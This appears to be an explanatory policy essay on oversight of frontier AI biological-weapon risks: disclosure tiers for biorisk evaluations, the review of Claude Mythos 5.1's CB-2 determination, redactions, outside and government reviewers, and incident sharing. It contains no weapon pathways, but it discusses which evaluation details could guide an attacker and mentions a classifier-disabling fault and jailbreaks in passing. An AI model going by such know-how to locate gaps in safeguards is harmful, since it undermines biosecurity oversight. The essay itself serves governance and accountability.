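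The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal weight, because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and described it as morally binding. An outside auditor could still be valuable if the company gives the auditor access to its biological tests and publishes the conclusions.

The Belfer Center considers American governance of frontier AI too dependent on voluntary restraint. It points out that the country has no comprehensive federal regime for model security, pre-deployment review, outside audits, incident reporting or halting a deployment. State laws cover some of this, mainly reporting, but neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

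### What falls to no one

Separate laws cover frontier AI developers and laboratories that handle dangerous agents. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring biological weapons and to control related materials. Each state decides how to do this, and the resolution creates no body to match suspicions raised by an AI developer with those raised by a DNA supplier. Many specialised biological tools and copies of open-weight models also fall outside the laws on AI developers.

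Nobody has a general duty to combine warning signs. Incident reports go to California's emergency services office under SB 53 and to European authorities under the EU AI Act. Both laws focus on serious incidents, not on the weak signals that pooling is meant to combine. Under California's definition, blocked requests and suspicious research projects would usually not count as critical safety incidents unless they led to harm. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the five cases it published in September 2026.

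Each developer assesses its own model and each supplier assesses its own orders, but no organisation has to assess the combined risk or compare it with the protections in place. A government could do this once a year, using developers' confidential test results and suppliers' screening records.

Nobody is responsible for testing the protections together. A government could run an exercise with harmless sequences and simulated warning signs, after agreeing on it with senior staff at the companies involved. The exercise would show whether a suspicion at an AI company reaches a DNA supplier, and whether a supplier's report reaches someone with the authority to investigate. Health agencies could also take part, since an alert can still save the agencies several days even after the first patients have fallen ill.

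## Disclosure when the risk assessment is itself sensitive

A government would need developers' test results and suppliers' screening records to test biological protections together, and both could help an attacker. A good biological risk assessment describes who could carry out an attack, which route they might take and which step would be hardest. Outside scientists need much of this information to judge whether the assessment is right, but an attacker could also use it to decide which routes are worth trying.

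An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Developers also worry about attention hazards, where a report interests someone in an idea they would otherwise have ignored. This can happen even if the report contains no technical detail.

### Method, result and pathway

A developer that tests a model for biological misuse could disclose its method, the result and the pathway. A bank that pays burglars to test its security has the same three things to disclose. The method is how the bank ran the test, including how many burglars it hired and how long they had. The result is how many got in, and the pathway is how they did it, perhaps through a window in the boiler room. Customers can judge the bank's security fairly well from the method and the result, while a thief mostly wants the pathway.

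Publishing detailed risk results can help an attacker choose a route to a weapon. If a developer assesses eight routes and publishes a risk rating for each, an attacker can see which one the developer considers most dangerous. A single rating for all eight would not reveal this.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that harmless pieces of information can also become harmful when combined. For example, one report might describe numbered tasks without scores, and another might give scores by task number. Anyone with both could work out where the model helps most.

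### What two sets of guidelines would publish

The Institute's appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives examples of what developers might share publicly and what they might restrict to a limited group. The industry's version, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), has three tiers: public disclosure, disclosure within trusted networks, and private disclosure.

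| | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Public: general framework, broad types of actor, factors used to rank scenarios, how the developer chose its experts | Public: research question, type of test, participants' backgrounds, limitations. Trusted networks: detailed methods of sensitive tests |
| Result | Limited group: risk estimates for specific scenarios | Public: main findings and general risk level. Trusted networks: detailed interpretation |
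| Pathway | Limited group: detailed scenarios, newly identified routes, specific pathogens | Trusted networks: full threat models. Private: exploitable weaknesses in a model |

Neither set of guidelines is binding, and both allow exceptions. The Institute recommends deciding case by case and consulting the government about sensitive findings. It also notes that export controls and rules on dual-use research may limit what a developer can say about its tests, and to whom.

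In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important vendors. Private disclosure goes only to those who need the information to protect against the risk, such as the model's developer. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a model's weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This resembles practice in computer security and makes sense for a jailbreak, but it would be a poor rule for pathways to a biological weapon, because fixing the model does not close them.

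The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, which is probably too restrictive. Outsiders could see how little power the laboratory trial with 153 novices had to detect a difference because its design was published. The trial's transcripts and notebooks were more sensitive, but SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of them changed the interpretation of the result.

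Experts consulted by the Forum also disagreed about disclosing model enhancements, the extra training or software that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Details could help someone misuse the model, but without them a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or to testers who made too little effort. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on enhancement, which seems a good compromise.

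How much a developer should publish may also depend on what it found. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Evidence for that claim is less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders have more reason to check it because a mistake could lead to an unsafe release. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall risk level.

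This is reasonable for any single test, but it would give the public more evidence for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. Details of a test that a model failed can also become more sensitive later, because they show which steps the developer considers important and a later model may pass.

### What readers of a 2026 system card could check

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers could clearly interpret the reported results of only these evaluations, because developers gave too little information about the others. Leading models now do well on many of these question sets, so developers have to rely more on the evidence that outsiders find hardest to check.

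In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for helping a well-resourced team develop new weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agreed that the model probably fell below the threshold but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

| A reader can check | A reader has to trust |
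|---|---|
| Whether the types of test fit the published wording of CB-2 | That the experts asked the right questions |
| That the verdict depends mainly on expert judgement | That the model's answers were as weak as the experts thought |
| The time and computing allowed in an RNA design task | That the model could not have done much better with more |
| That Anthropic had apparently added no automated CB-2 test since 28 May 2026 | That unpublished results support the same conclusion |

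The expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The reviewers could not be sure of the total, although publishing it would not help an attacker.

The RNA task shows how useful harmless details can be. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, access to a specialised processor and an allowance of one million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources, and suspected that a larger allowance would have raised the model's score. Their estimate is rough, since they priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and those figures alone imply a factor of six to 15. Anthropic could settle whether a larger allowance raises the score by publishing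 results for several allowances, without revealing anything about a weapon.

Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological weapons risks, although it gave outside organisations a near-final version to assess other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously. Sensitivity explains why Anthropic might not publish the evidence, but not why it would withhold it from a suitable reviewer.

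Anthropic's Risk Reports also contain explicit redactions. In the contents list of the February 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted", so the list does not show whether the appendix concerned biology. In August the company removed its entire account of an incident relevant to whether its models behave as intended.

Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, and the company aims to give a brief reason. This is useful, but it covers only text that someone wrote and then removed. If the report's drafters left out an awkward test result from the start, there would be no redaction to disclose.

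A reporting checklist can reveal some of these omissions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version of STREAM covers chemical and biological question sets, but not the expert judgements on which the Mythos 5.1 verdict mostly depends. A checklist also shows only whether a developer reported something, not whether what it reported is true.

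### Testing by governments

A government body can test a model on questions the developer has never seen and compare the results with classified intelligence about real groups. It can therefore verify the model's abilities and judge whether the developer chose realistic threats, whereas private reviewers cannot easily do both.

The public may still learn little about a particular model. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported protocol-writing results in December 2025 that gave readers information about the industry but did not show whether a given company's risk assessment was sound.

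Governments have their own conflicts of interest. CAISI, the American testing centre, is also supposed to promote American AI, so an alarming finding about an American model could be unwelcome. The British institute relies largely on developers' cooperation and could lose access to their models if it criticised them too harshly. Secrecy makes either problem harder to detect. A government could reduce that secrecy by publishing, for each model, which risks it tested and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

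### Outside reviewers with confidential access

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report shows what confidential access can add, although the section it reviewed concerned automated AI research, not biology. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A member of the public might have noticed the weak argument but could not have known whether the missing passages fixed it.

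Under Anthropic's policy, full external reviewers receive everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They publish their disagreements and state whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement. This last statement is especially useful in biology, because it lets a reviewer tell readers that redacted information is important without revealing it.

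The policy bars organisations and individuals with a financial interest in Anthropic from acting as reviewers, as well as individuals with close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against using teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. This still allows teams that depend heavily on such work, and few people understand both language models and biological weapons. SecureBio is an obvious candidate, but it also writes tests that developers use. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

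A larger weakness is that the policy requires external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could therefore withhold most of its biological evidence without being required to get a review, as long as its models remained below that threshold. When review is not required, the company or the trust decides whether to have one.

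An outside expert who sees only a finished report can judge whether the science is worrying, but needs the underlying conversations to judge whether the company described them fairly. Before Anthropic published its September cases of possible biological misuse, it showed the report to Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and public health expert. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she considered the findings real-world evidence for existing concerns about covert misuse.

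Anthropic has also tried review by its own staff and model. It promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously. These employees know the company well but depend on it for their jobs. For the August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reported that the model's review took 24 minutes and concluded that Anthropic could have published an abstract version of the redacted incident. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism, but a developer's model cannot provide independent assurance about that developer, especially when the report assesses the model itself.

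### Full reports to regulators and the right to redact

Developers could send full reports to a regulator and publish summaries. Those that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out sensitive material. An official can check the summary against the full report, ask questions and request more tests.

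Disclosing sensitive risk assessments to a regulator works only if the regulator employs people who can find a flaw in a biological argument. Collecting every developer's threat models in one office would also create an attractive target for spies. And regulators can become too close to the companies they oversee. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework that gives priority to biological weapons and three other risks. A government agency would review at least once a year which developers the framework should cover, and industry would contribute to that review, so companies would have a say in who faced the rules.

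California's SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If harm occurs later, investigators can compare that text with the public version, although these requirements do not verify any of the developer's claims.

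Developers have a conflict of interest because they decide what to remove, and the same provision covers both dangerous biological information and commercial secrets. Anthropic's own list of reasons for redaction also includes both. Developers should label each redaction with its specific reason so that readers know whether it protects the public or the company. A regulator could then check a random sample of the labels.

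### Sharing incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notice to the people who can act on it. They often don't need all the sensitive detail in a full risk assessment. When Anthropic disclosed the setting that had switched off its classifiers, other developers could look for the same fault without learning anything about biology. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly for that reason.

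Reports of suspected misuse are harder to share safely because the user's project may itself be the hazard. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes publishing case studies and sharing further intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Those partners should include DNA suppliers when a case involves a physical order.

### Secrecy as cover for weak evidence

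A sceptic can object that secrecy lets a company call a model safe or dangerous while refusing to show the tests. Calling it dangerous can also be profitable, since this advertises the model's capabilities and may encourage rules that burden competitors, particularly those that publish open-weight models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

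Developers can reply that publishing a pathway is irreversible, whereas they can correct excessive secrecy later. They can also point out that outsiders have found serious weaknesses without seeing any pathway. The criticisms of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, for example, concerned the number of experts, the model's computing allowance, the age of the tests and the lack of outside review.

That reply justifies withholding pathways, but it also leaves developers no good reason to withhold their methods. If a developer does not disclose how many experts it consulted or how long they worked, readers should give its conclusion little weight, whether reassuring or alarming. When evidence must remain secret, an independent reviewer should check whether the developer has either understated or exaggerated the danger.

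Before testing begins, a developer could also give an outside reviewer a list of the methods, scores and limitations it intends to publish. If a result proved too dangerous to publish, the developer would need the reviewer's agreement to withhold it and would announce that it had withheld something. This would make it much harder for developers to hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.
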